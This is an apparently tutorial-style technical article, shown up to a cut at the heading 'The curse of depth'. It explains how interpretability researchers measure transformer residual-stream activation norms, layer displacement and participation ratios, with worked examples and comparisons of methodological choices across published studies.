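# Measuring how representations change across transformer layers: activation norms, displacement and the participation ratio

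## What a transformer layer adds, and what can be measured about it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each short piece of the text, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes the vectors, and the model uses the final ones to predict the next piece of text. To track these changes, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, measure how long the vectors are (the activation norm), how far a layer moves them (displacement), and how many directions they spread over (the participation ratio and related counts).

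### Tokens, sublayers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has its own starting vector, called its embedding, and the number of coordinates in that vector is the model's width, d. For example, the open-weight model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, a width of 5,120 and 52 layers.

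Every layer contains two sublayers, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe in detail. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. For each token it takes weighted averages over that token and the ones before it, with weights that the model computes from the vectors themselves, and applies learned matrices to the results. The feed-forward sublayer (MLP in many papers) works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the product, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to width d. Neither output replaces the vector. The layer adds both to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out in steps that come to the following, for layer l at one token position:

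```
a(l)   = Attention(Norm(h(l)))
m(l)   = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))
h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)
```

Here h(l) is the vector on entry to the layer, and Norm is a rescaling step to which the next part turns. Everything the layer contributes is in the sum a(l) + m(l). Calling that sum f(l), the whole layer becomes

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(l),

and f(l) is the layer's update. Anyone who has the vectors before and after the layer can get it by subtraction.

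Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from the embedding h(0), gives h(l) = h(0) + f(0) + … + f(l−1). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own. The paper describes sublayers as "reading" from the stream, which means multiplying it by a matrix, and "writing" to it, which means adding to it. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

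After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at position 0 of every input. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so position 0 attends only to itself, and its vector at any given layer is the same for every text. All later positions can attend to it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) explains that the attention weights at a position must sum to one, so when no token is worth attending to, the surplus weight collects on a token with little content, typically the first. A few coordinates at such a position can be hundreds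 or thousands of times larger than usual (massive activations), enough to distort an average over all tokens.

### Why a sublayer's input has a direction but no length

The Norm step comes in two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) describes LayerNorm as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1) and scaling the remainder to length √d. At a width of 4,096, that length is 64, whatever the vector's original length. Both versions then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, and LayerNorm usually adds a learned shift.

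Now take a vector and double it. Its root mean square doubles too, so the quotient stays the same. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, derive the scale invariance of RMSNorm from exactly this property, and Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, had already shown that LayerNorm gives the same result when a single input changes scale. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the invariance is very close but not perfect.)

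The original transformer normalised the stream itself after each addition. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong et al., 2020) analysed pre-normalisation, which has since become standard. Pre-normalisation puts a Norm step before each sublayer and another before the prediction. Each sublayer receives a normalised copy of the stream, while the stream itself keeps the length that the additions give it. Two residual vectors that differ only in length therefore produce the same sublayer output.

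Gupta and colleagues passed one million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models to measure this effect. In Llama-2-7B, the residual vectors had an average length of 44 and a maximum of 3,288. After a layer's first normalisation, the average was 26 and the maximum 38. The average is below 64 because the learned gains shrink the vector. The gains also change its direction, by about 17° on average in this model, but this change depends only on the direction of the incoming vector, so the argument still holds.

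The stream's length still affects how far later updates can turn it. A unit-length update at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns that vector by 45°, while the same update turns a vector of length 10 by less than 6°. Since the stream tends to lengthen with depth, Csordás and colleagues expect its direction to be harder for later layers to change. Length also affects training, because the gradient that passes back through a normalisation step shrinks as the vector grows. McClendon and colleagues treat this effect as the reason large activations are useful to a model.

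Designers can also change the length of the state vector without changing the computation. Beam, the Reflection AI model, normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, and after the n-th addition it multiplies the whole sum by 1/√n. The new state is therefore √((n−1)/n) times the old state plus 1/√n times the new sublayer output. At n = 4, the model keeps 0.87 of the old vector and adds half of the new output. RMSNorm cancels any overall factor, so this scaling does not alter what the following sublayers receive. It does change the norms greatly, and the difference between successive states now includes the shrinkage of the old vector as well as the new output. A curve of norms or displacements therefore partly reflects design conventions. Some newer designs do not follow the equation h(l+1) = h(l) + f(l) at all. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists two: Hyper-Connections, which keep several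 parallel streams, and Attention Residuals, which replace the plain sum with a learned combination over depth. Researchers need to redefine the measures for such models before comparing them with older results.

### The activations of one layer as a cloud of points

To describe a layer, as opposed to a single vector, researchers run many tokens through the model and stack the vectors from that layer into an activation matrix X. Each row is a sample and each column a coordinate, so 2,000 tokens from Beam would give a matrix of 2,000 by 5,120. One can picture the rows as a cloud of points in a space with 5,120 dimensions. The average row, m, is the centre of the cloud. Subtracting m from every row gives the centred matrix Xc, and the covariance matrix is

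C = XcᵀXc / n,

where n is the number of rows. The diagonal of C holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-dimensional cloud of points centred on the origin, in which both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The points fill an ellipse along the rising diagonal, a shape that can't be seen from either coordinate alone. The variance is 1.8 along the diagonal and 0.2 at right angles to it. These directions are the cloud's principal directions, and these variances are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix C. In general, a unit vector u is a principal direction if Cu = λu, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance of the cloud along u. A cloud in d dimensions has d eigenvalues, which together make up its covariance spectrum. Their sum is the total variance,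 which is 2 in this example.

Rudman and colleagues rotate this cloud by 120° and by 240°. Each rotation changes the entries of C but not its eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating a model's whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. By that argument, the coordinate axes should have no special meaning. Some coordinates do stand out in trained models, however, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm. Researchers can use lengths, distances and eigenvalues without resolving why this happens, because rotating the axes doesn't change these quantities.

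The mean and the spectrum also determine the average squared length of the rows, which equals the squared length of m plus the total variance. Norms therefore depend on both how far the cloud is from the origin and how large it is, while the covariance describes only its size and shape.

A cloud is isotropic when C is proportional to the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are equal and the cloud is round. It is anisotropic when a few directions hold most of the variance. In the ellipse above, the larger direction holds 90%. Language models can be far more anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) examined 21 models. In one group, two principal directions covered 98% of the variance at a particular layer, whether the model was 1,024 or 5,120 wide. The other models needed at least 20 directions to cover that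 much. The paper also trained classifiers to identify a token's language and found that at these layers the information lay in the low-variance directions, so variance was a poor guide to importance in that case.

In an older, looser sense, recounted by Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, anisotropy means that the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated tokens have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). Rudman and colleagues object that average cosine similarity mostly reflects the mean. Moving the example cloud ten units to the right gives random pairs of points an average cosine of about 0.99 but leaves the eigenvalues at 1.8 and 0.2. Conversely, a centred cloud whose variance is 75 times larger in one direction than in the other scores as perfectly isotropic by average cosine. This problem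 affects language models, since the coordinates of the mean vector in GPT-2 ranged from −32 to 198. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) keeps the two meanings separate by computing both the average cosine and IsoScore, a measure based on the eigenvalues, at each layer. Bernas and colleagues cite evidence that full isotropy is not always compatible with clustered representations, which a classifier may need, so anisotropy may not be the defect that early work assumed.

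### Length, displacement and spread can change separately

Suppose that a layer acts on the elliptical cloud in one of the following ways. Length and displacement are root-mean-square values over the points.

| Effect of the layer on every point | Length afterwards | Displacement | Eigenvalues afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 0 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Rotation by 90° about the origin | 1.41 | 2.00 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
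| Doubling | 2.83 | 1.41 | 7.2 and 0.8 |
| Shift of 10 units to the right | 10.10 | 10.00 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Rotation by 26.6° about the origin | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Stretching the ellipse into a circle | 1.41 | 0.65 | 1 and 1 |

The 90° rotation sends a point (x, y) to (−y, x). The update is (−x−y, x−y), so each point moves √2 times its distance from the origin. The covariance between the two coordinates changes from 0.8 to −0.8, and the ellipse now lies along the other diagonal. The length of every vector and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay the same, so plots of norms and spectra alone would not show that the layer had done anything.

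In the last two rows of the table, by contrast, length and displacement are the same, and only the spectrum distinguishes a cloud that has turned from one that has changed shape. The participation ratio summarises that spectrum as an effective number of directions. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, notes that it equals the full width for an isotropic cloud and 1 for a cloud on a line. It is about 1.2 for the ellipse and 2 for the circle. Doubling the ellipse leaves the ratio at 1.2 because both eigenvalues grow by the same factor. In a pre-normalised model, doubling also leaves the next sublayer's input unchanged.

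Real layers combine these effects. Oskin found that the residual norm grew by a factor of 1.74 in the last part of a 12-layer model. Rotation alone can't produce this growth because it preserves the norm.

### The appeal of one number per layer

Measuring these quantities takes only ordinary runs of the model on unlabelled text, with no gradients and no extra classifier to train. Storage is the main constraint for anyone who keeps every vector (Gupta and colleagues needed about 4 terabytes for Llama-3-8B), but running totals are enough to compute a mean and a covariance. Each measure gives one number per layer, so models are easy to compare by plotting the numbers against depth. For instance, *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) compares total variance, participation ratio and effective rank (another soft count) in an ordinary network and one that handles norm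 and direction separately. The counts rise markedly in the later layers of the ordinary network but stay comparatively level in the other.

Researchers sometimes read a jump in such a curve as a sign that something particular happens at that layer. Csordás and colleagues ran ten mathematics problems through Llama 3.1 70B and found that the size of the updates, relative to the residual stream, fell sharply near the middle of the network. They took this as a sign of a "possible phase change" and then skipped layers to see the effect. Oskin goes further, dividing his 12-layer model into two phases and calling the boundary between them "a real location in the network".

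A jump in these measurements is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in what the vectors represent. A rotation can produce a large displacement that later weights compensate for. Oskin inserted fixed rotations into models before training, and the runs that converged performed about as well as ordinary ones. A property of the input can also lie in directions with so little variance that it barely affects the spectrum, as the language of a token did in the multilingual comparison. A jump might still be a good clue in trained models, but testing this requires inputs that differ in a known way and interventions on the layers.

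## Choosing which activations to compare

Before computing a norm or an eigenvalue, a researcher must decide where in each layer to read the residual stream, which tokens to keep, which texts to run, and what each row of the activation matrix represents. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of measure. Two papers can report the participation ratio of layer 12 in the same model but measure different things if one uses a row for each token and the other uses a row for each text.

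### Where in the layer to read

A pre-normalised layer adds to the residual stream twice, so a researcher can read the stream before attention, as h(l), between the sublayers, as h(l) + a(l), or after the block, as h(l+1). The state after one block is also the state before the next layer's attention, so the "before attention" and "after the block" conventions differ only in numbering. The same jump can therefore appear at layer 12 in one paper and layer 13 in another.

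One reading per layer is enough for most depth profiles, but it combines the changes made by the attention and feed-forward sublayers. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, took a reading for each sublayer of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 64 states from 32 layers. The activations consistently moved less across attention than across the feed-forward sublayer, in both distance and angle. A curve through all 64 states therefore alternates between smaller and larger steps, which a reader could mistake for differences between layers.

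Reading activations after a normalisation step suits questions about what the next sublayer can respond to. But normalisation removes the vector's length, and its learned gains differ between layers, which causes some of the measured change. Normalised and unnormalised activations are easy to mix by accident. For example, some software libraries return the last state after the final normalisation but all earlier states unnormalised, which makes the norm curve jump or drop at its last point.

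### Which tokens to keep

In a model where tokens attend only backwards, only the last token can draw on the whole input, and the model uses it to predict the next token. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) compared pooling rules for probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. Last-token vectors gave higher accuracy at the final layer for every model on both tasks. However, a last-token vector also reflects which token comes last, so the vectors for a text that ends in a full stop and one that ends in a noun differ for a trivial reason.

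Averaging over tokens dilutes that effect but discards all variation within the text. The average also depends on which tokens are included. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) measured how closely averaged vectors from a language model match those of a vision model. For prompt tokens, the match was best at intermediate layers, but those layers had no such advantage for tokens the model had generated. Averaging over both kinds of token would combine two different patterns across layers.

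Keeping every token preserves the most information but takes the most storage. It also means that token position can affect the comparison. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B at positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. In each layer, entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, and this happened later in deeper layers. Differences between 20-token and 500-token prompts may therefore reflect position as well as content.

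### Which texts to run

General text, such as Wikipedia articles or web pages, suits questions about a model as a whole, while task prompts suit questions about one kind of task. Task prompts tend to share a format, which makes them more alike than passages of ordinary text. The choice of corpus may matter less when the aim is only to rank models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed the participation ratio and the effective rank for eight models on an encyclopaedia corpus and two sets of instructions, and the order of the models stayed broadly the same. They advise comparing absolute values only under a fixed protocol.

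To conclude that a curve responds to a particular property, a researcher needs texts that differ in that property and little else. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, wrote 760 plausible sentences and 760 implausible ones on a fixed template, pairing "The baker near the school bakes bread" with a version ending in "sunlight". Such narrow material is a poor guide to the model's usual range of activations, so the difference between the two conditions is more informative than either value alone. Shuffling the words of existing text takes less work and keeps the vocabulary the same. Fernando and Guitchounts did this with their Wikipedia extracts, leaving the BOS token in place.

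### What one row stands for

Of all these choices, the meaning of a row usually changes the result most, and it can give one model depth profiles of opposite shape. There are three common versions:

(a) The rows are the tokens of one prompt. The researcher computes the measure for each prompt and averages the results. The average shows how varied the tokens are within a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method on about 7,500 school mathematics problems.

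The activation matrix can have one row per prompt. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) made each row by averaging the token vectors in a web passage, using 10,000 passages and sixteen models. Comparing these rows shows how texts differ from one another.

(c) The rows are all tokens of all prompts, so the measurement mixes variation within prompts with variation between them. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the tokens of 100 prompts in this way.

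A short calculation connects them. Take a token vector x from prompt p, let m_p be the mean of that prompt's tokens, and let m be the mean of all tokens. Then

x − m = (x − m_p) + (m_p − m).

The covariance matrix averages the products of these deviations. The cross terms cancel, because deviations from a prompt's own mean sum to zero. If all prompts have the same number of tokens, what remains is

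C = W + B,

where W is the average of the prompts' own covariance matrices and B is the covariance matrix of the prompt means. (For prompts of unequal length the identity still holds if each prompt counts in proportion to its tokens, which gives long prompts more influence.) Version (c) measures C. Version (b), with averaged tokens, measures B. Version (a) measures the matrices that make up W, one at a time. A last-token vector fits none of these exactly, since it contains its prompt's mean plus its own deviation from it.

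Total variance adds up in the same way, but participation ratios don't. Suppose prompt 1 has the token activations (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0), and prompt 2 has (−2, 0, 1) and (−2, 0, −1).

| Covariance matrix | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Within prompts, W | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |
| Between prompts, B | 4, 0, 0 | 1 |
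| Pooled, C | 4, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |

C has a lower ratio than one of its parts because most of its variance comes from the distance between the prompts. If the prompts are closer together, with means at 0.71 and −0.71 on the first axis instead of 2 and −2, the eigenvalue of B falls to 0.5. The ratio of B stays at 1 and nothing changes within the prompts, but the ratio of C doubles to 3 because its three eigenvalues are now equal.

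The participation ratio of C is at most the sum of the ratios of W and B. It can exceed the average ratio of single prompts plus the ratio of B, as it does here (3 against 1 + 1), because activations may vary in different directions in different prompts. Averaging the covariance matrices before computing the ratio can therefore give a different result from averaging the ratios of single prompts.

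*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports participation ratios for text embeddings of metaphors written by 15 language models. The groups are models instead of prompts, and the vectors do not come from a residual stream, but the same algebra applies. With a plain instruction, the average ratio within a model was 9.3, the ratio between models was 4.59 and the pooled ratio was 13.8, close to the sum of the other two. When the instruction described the writer as a poet known for startling imagery, the values were 19.2, about 5.8 and 44.8, so the pooled ratio was well above the sum.

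The pooled ratio can rise from one layer to the next because the tokens of each prompt spread out, different prompts begin to vary in different directions, or the prompts move closer together. Measuring W and B separately distinguishes these causes, although W and B are not fully independent. *Layer by Layer* (2025) argues theoretically that squeezing the tokens of every prompt together limits how diverse the prompt vectors can be.

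The identity works for any grouping. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups tokens by vocabulary item, so all occurrences of "bank" form one group. In 13 of 14 models, between 79% and 91% of the total variance lay within these groups, and in GPT-2 XL the share was 69%. Most of the variance in a pooled matrix therefore comes from the same token appearing in different contexts, and much less comes from differences between tokens.

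### Subtracting a mean

Some studies skip centring and work with XᵀX/n, which equals C + mmᵀ. The extra term adds the squared length of the mean vector to the sum of the eigenvalues, usually producing one large eigenvalue. For the elliptical cloud of the previous section, shifted ten units to the right, the participation ratio is 1.22 with centring and 1.02 without.

The participation ratio of centred activations measures how many directions the vectors differ along, while the ratio of uncentred activations measures how many directions it takes to cover the vectors themselves, including what they all share. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues leave the mean in because they want to know whether one very large token vector dominates the matrix. In the metaphor study, the more inventive instructions raised the ratio with or without centring, but the uncentred values were smaller because the shared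 direction accounted for so much of the spectrum.

The result also depends on which mean the researcher subtracts. Subtracting each prompt's mean before pooling removes B and leaves only W, while subtracting the overall mean keeps both. Chakraborty and colleagues write that they centre "across tokens" and then pool the prompts, which could describe either procedure. In one analysis, Fernando and Guitchounts stack all 64 reading points into a single matrix and subtract one common mean. This keeps the differences between the layers' average positions, which should stay in the data when the aim is to trace a path through the network. Centring each layer separately would remove them.

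### Rescaling the vectors

Raw vectors suit questions about size, but a vector ten times as long as another has much more influence on any average or covariance. Scaling each token's vector to unit length gives every token the same weight and limits the comparison to direction, which is close to the information a pre-normalised sublayer receives.

Tokens with unusually long activations can have a large effect on an average. Gahtan and colleagues summarise each model by its effective depth, a soft count of the distinguishable states the residual stream passes through, and compare it with the value expected if all updates were unrelated. Fifteen of their sixteen models fell below that value. Gemma-3-12B, whose first token's activation can be 11 times as long as a typical one, was about 18% above it. When they scaled the activations to unit length before averaging, Gemma-3-12B fell to at least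 27% below the expected value, in line with the other models.

Order matters when scaling goes together with centring. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) subtracts the mean over a prompt's positions and, in one variant, then normalises each token. A token close to the prompt's average ends up with the same weight as one far from it. Normalising first and subtracting the mean afterwards would preserve that difference. (This paper arranges its covariances as a table of position against position, so that entries line up with parts of the prompt. The non-zero eigenvalues are the usual ones multiplied by a constant, and the participation ratio is therefore unchanged.)

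A third option is to standardise each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation over the rows. This stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating and makes the ratio depend on how strongly the coordinates vary together. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou use a robust version, with the median in place of the mean and the interquartile range in place of the standard deviation. However, standardising makes the result depend on the coordinate axes, which is a concern for anyone who regards the axes of the residual stream as arbitrary. In the elliptical cloud both coordinates already have variance 1, so standardising changes nothing and the ratio stays at 1.22. Turning the same cloud by 45°, so that its long side lies along an axis, gives the coordinates variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Standardising then makes both variances 1, and the ratio becomes 2.

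### Models of different depth and width

To compare a 24-layer model with a 64-layer one, researchers usually divide the layer number by the number of layers. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares models at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their depth, and warns that the same percentage can correspond to different layer numbers in different models. In a 32-layer model, these readings are eight layers apart, so a change that lasts only a few layers can fall between them.

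Matching layers by relative depth assumes that a deeper network is a stretched version of a shallower one, which is doubtful near the ends. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) found that the first and last layers rotate the hidden state by nearly 90°, while most middle layers rotate it by similarly small angles. The first layer is 8% of the depth of a 12-layer model but less than 2% of a 64-layer one, so it is better to match these large rotations across models by counting layers from the nearer end.

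Dividing a measured value by depth can also mislead. Gahtan and colleagues show that if a network of L layers added completely unrelated updates of equal size, its effective depth would be 2L/(L+1), which is always below 2. As a fraction of depth, that is 0.12 for 16 layers and 0.03 for 64. The deeper model would appear to waste more of its layers, even though the updates in both models are as diverse as this construction allows.

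Dividing the participation ratio by the width d gives the share of available directions in use. This makes sense if activations in wider models spread across more directions. If they don't, the division creates a trend. For example, a participation ratio of 2 becomes 0.0020 at width 1,024 and 0.0004 at width 5,120. Chakraborty and colleagues divide by the number of tokens or the width, whichever is smaller. For a model of width 4,096, 100 prompts cut to 20 tokens give a divisor of 2,000, which rises to 4,096 once the prompts are long enough to supply that many tokens. Part of any change with prompt length then comes from the divisor. Reporting the undivided participation ratio next to the fraction avoids this problem.

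### Published choices and what to report

| Study | One row is | Reading point | Texts | Mean and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | a token of one prompt | each layer | 7,500 mathematics problems | mean kept, raw |
| *How Language Models Compress and Compare* | a token of one prompt | each layer | prompts with answer options | prompt mean removed; raw or unit length |
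| Gahtan and colleagues | the average token of a passage | after each layer | 10,000 web passages | mean over passages removed; raw, unit length as a check |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | the last token of a text | before attention and before the feed-forward sublayer | Wikipedia extracts | raw; one mean for all layers in the principal-direction analysis |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | all tokens of a sentence, joined end to end | each layer | 1,520 matched sentences | median removed, divided by interquartile range |
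| Chakraborty and colleagues | any token of any prompt | last layer for the main results | 100 instruction texts | mean removed, raw; ratio divided by tokens or width |

No two rows agree on everything, so the values in these papers are not directly comparable. A report that others can check and reuse should state:

- the exact model, its depth and width, and whether layer 0 means the embedding or the first layer
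- the reading point within the layer, and whether any state, including the last, has passed through normalisation
- which tokens it uses, at which positions, and whether they include the first token or text that the model generated
- the source, number and length of the texts and, for matched pairs, exactly what differs
- what one row is, and how many rows and columns the matrix has, since small samples distort the counts
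- whether it averages covariance matrices or finished values over prompts
- which mean it subtracts, how it rescales the vectors, and in what order
- absolute layer numbers next to relative depths, and undivided counts next to fractions of width

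## Measuring size: how activation norms grow with depth

The activation norm is the easiest of these measures to compute, and in most language models it rises with depth. Researchers disagree about whether the rise is useful to a model or a flaw in the architecture. The norm's growth with depth can't settle this alone, because layers that behave quite differently can produce nearly the same growth.

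### Mean, median and growth factor

The norm of a residual vector h is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, written |h|. Averaging |h(l)| over all the chosen tokens gives the mean norm of layer l, M(l). The growth factor of the layer is

g(l) = M(l+1) / M(l).

Growth factors multiply, so a factor of 1.05 at each of ten layers lengthens the average vector by 63%. Researchers summarise the growth from layer a to layer b with the constant per-layer factor that would give the same total, (M(b)/M(a))^(1/(b−a)). A constant growth factor appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

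A few very long vectors can dominate the mean norm and hide changes in the rest. Suppose three tokens have norms of 50, 60 and 3,000, and a layer changes them to 55, 66 and 3,000. The mean grows by 0.4% and the median by 10%. Since the first token of a text often has an extreme norm, it is best to plot it separately and to report the median with the mean.

Norms also depend on width. If the coordinates of a vector average zero, its norm is √d times their standard deviation, so coordinates of the same typical size give a larger norm in a wider model. Dividing by √d removes this effect. By default, the popular interpretability library TransformerLens also changes the stream slightly, by rewriting a LayerNorm model's weights so that the coordinates of every residual vector average exactly zero. This should rarely matter much, because Gupta and colleagues found that residual vectors have almost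 no component along (1, 1, …, 1) on average, even in models with RMSNorm.

### Why adding an update usually lengthens the vector

For a layer with input h and update f, the squared norm of the sum is

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2h·f + |f|².

The last term is never negative, so the vector can only shrink if h·f is negative enough to outweigh it. Let r = |f|/|h| be the relative length of the update and θ the angle between f and h. Dividing by |h|² and taking the square root gives the growth factor for this vector:

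g = √(1 + 2r cos θ + r²).

The vector gets longer whenever cos θ is above −r/2. For r = 0.3, that means any angle below about 99°. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so an update in a random direction would almost always lengthen the vector. A layer can shorten the vector only with an update that points partly in the opposite direction.

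If every update is at right angles to the current vector, the middle term vanishes. If the starting vector and all the updates also have length 1, each layer adds 1 to the squared norm, so the norm is √(1+n) after n updates, or 5.7 after 32. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) gets the same square-root growth from updates in independent random directions, which are at right angles on average.

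If each update instead has a constant relative length r, every layer multiplies the norm by √(1+r²), so the norm grows exponentially. For r = 0.3, the factor is 1.044 per layer, or 7.9 over 48 layers.

| Updates so far (n) | Norm, updates of length 1 | Turn by the n-th update | Norm, updates of relative length 0.3 | Turn by the n-th update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 45° | 1.04 | 16.7° |
| 8 | 3.0 | 19.5° | 1.4 | 16.7° |
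| 16 | 4.1 | 14.0° | 2.0 | 16.7° |
| 32 | 5.7 | 10.0° | 4.0 | 16.7° |
| 48 | 7.0 | 8.2° | 7.9 | 16.7° |

After 48 layers the two norms are similar, but the last layer turns the vector twice as far in the exponential case, which requires an update 7.6 times as long as the first layer's. A network's total norm growth is therefore a poor guide to how much its late layers do. The shape of the growth curve is a better one, because when the norm is plotted on a logarithmic axis, square-root growth flattens out while exponential growth stays straight.

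The growth factor g depends on the update's direction as well as its relative length r. An update parallel to h gives g = 1 + r, so a growth factor of 1.045 could come from a parallel update of relative length 0.045 or a perpendicular one of 0.30. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute the exponential growth they observe to updates "approximately aligned" with the stream, but the formula they give, √(1+r²), is for perpendicular updates.

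### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured the norm on dozens of prompts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and repeated the measurement on smaller GPT-2 models and on the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, nearly fivefold in total. In most of the other models, it also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the two smallest models and fell in some of the models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia.

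Their first idea was that a sublayer's output is proportional to its input, so each addition multiplies the stream. Normalisation rules this out, since it keeps the length of a sublayer's input about the same. Yet the outputs of both sublayers grew along with the stream, although attention's seemed to fall behind from about layer 30. Heimersheim and Turner considered two explanations:

- Later layers have larger weights or normalisation gains, which produce longer outputs from inputs of the same length.
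- Some property of the stream survives normalisation and affects the length of the output. For example, one vector might match the pattern that a single neuron responds to, while another of equal length matches the patterns of two neurons and so produces a longer output.

The matrices that turn an attention head's input into its output grew with depth at about the same rate as the real attention outputs, which supports the larger-weights explanation. However, only the growth rates matched. Random inputs passed through all 25 heads of a layer gave a summed output about five times as long as the real one.

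For the feed-forward sublayers, they fed random vectors of a fixed length into every layer. The inputs don't depend on the layer, so any growth in the outputs has to come from the weights. Between layers 30 and 43, these outputs grew at the same rate as the real ones. They were again too long, and the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real residual vectors did. None of the individual weight matrices grew at the expected rate, but the fraction of active neurons grew from layer 5 to about layer 20.

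So larger weights or gains probably account for much of the growth, but the experiments don't rule out that the content of the stream also contributes. They also don't separate the effect of weights from that of gains, because the software had merged each normalisation gain into the matrix after it.

The measurements also show that the right-angle model is too simple here. When Heimersheim and Turner added the sublayer outputs to the stream as if they were uncorrelated with it, the result grew much less than the real stream. Perfectly aligned outputs would have made it grow far more than the real stream. The real updates must therefore point partly along the existing vector, although Heimersheim and Turner don't measure by how much.

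They favour the hypothesis that models learn this growth because old content is hard to erase. To delete a vector v from the stream, a layer would have to write −v at exactly the right length. But the layer only receives a normalised copy of the stream, which doesn't preserve v's length. It is easier to write new content slightly larger than the old, so that the old content shrinks relative to the whole stream. At 4.5% growth per layer, content that later layers leave unchanged loses half its share of the stream's length in about 16 layers.

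This explanation is plausible, but Heimersheim and Turner didn't test it directly. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models count against a strict version of it, because a norm can only fall if layers cancel part of the existing vector. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that those models may have learned to predict the normalisation factor well enough to do this. Cancelling should be easiest at the first token, whose vector is the same for every text, and its norm follows a different curve from that of other tokens.

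### Growth in later models

Dhor and Chen (2026) measured the norm in three models in *Intrinsic Structure*, which treats depth as time in a dynamical system. Over the range of layers they analysed, it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. The norm therefore grows in models newer than GPT-2 too, but the amount varies a good deal. Gemma's figure may be lower because Gemma 2 normalises each sublayer's output as well as its input, which changes how much a layer can add.

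Dhor and Chen also give per-layer growth factors of 1.111 for GPT-2 small, 1.077 for Gemma and 1.326 for Qwen. They fitted a linear model to predict each layer's state from the previous one, and it gave similar rates, all within 3%. These factors can't apply to every layer. Qwen3-8B-Base has 36 layers, and growth of 1.326 per layer would compound to more than 25,000, but the measured total is 4.4. The factors presumably describe only the layers where the norm grows faster, so they shouldn't be compared with GPT-2 XL's 1.045, which is an average over 36 layers. To be useful to others, a growth rate has to be reported with the layers it covers.

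Gupta and colleagues ran seven models on Wikipedia text and found that the norm also rose with depth, most steeply in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

### The curse of depth

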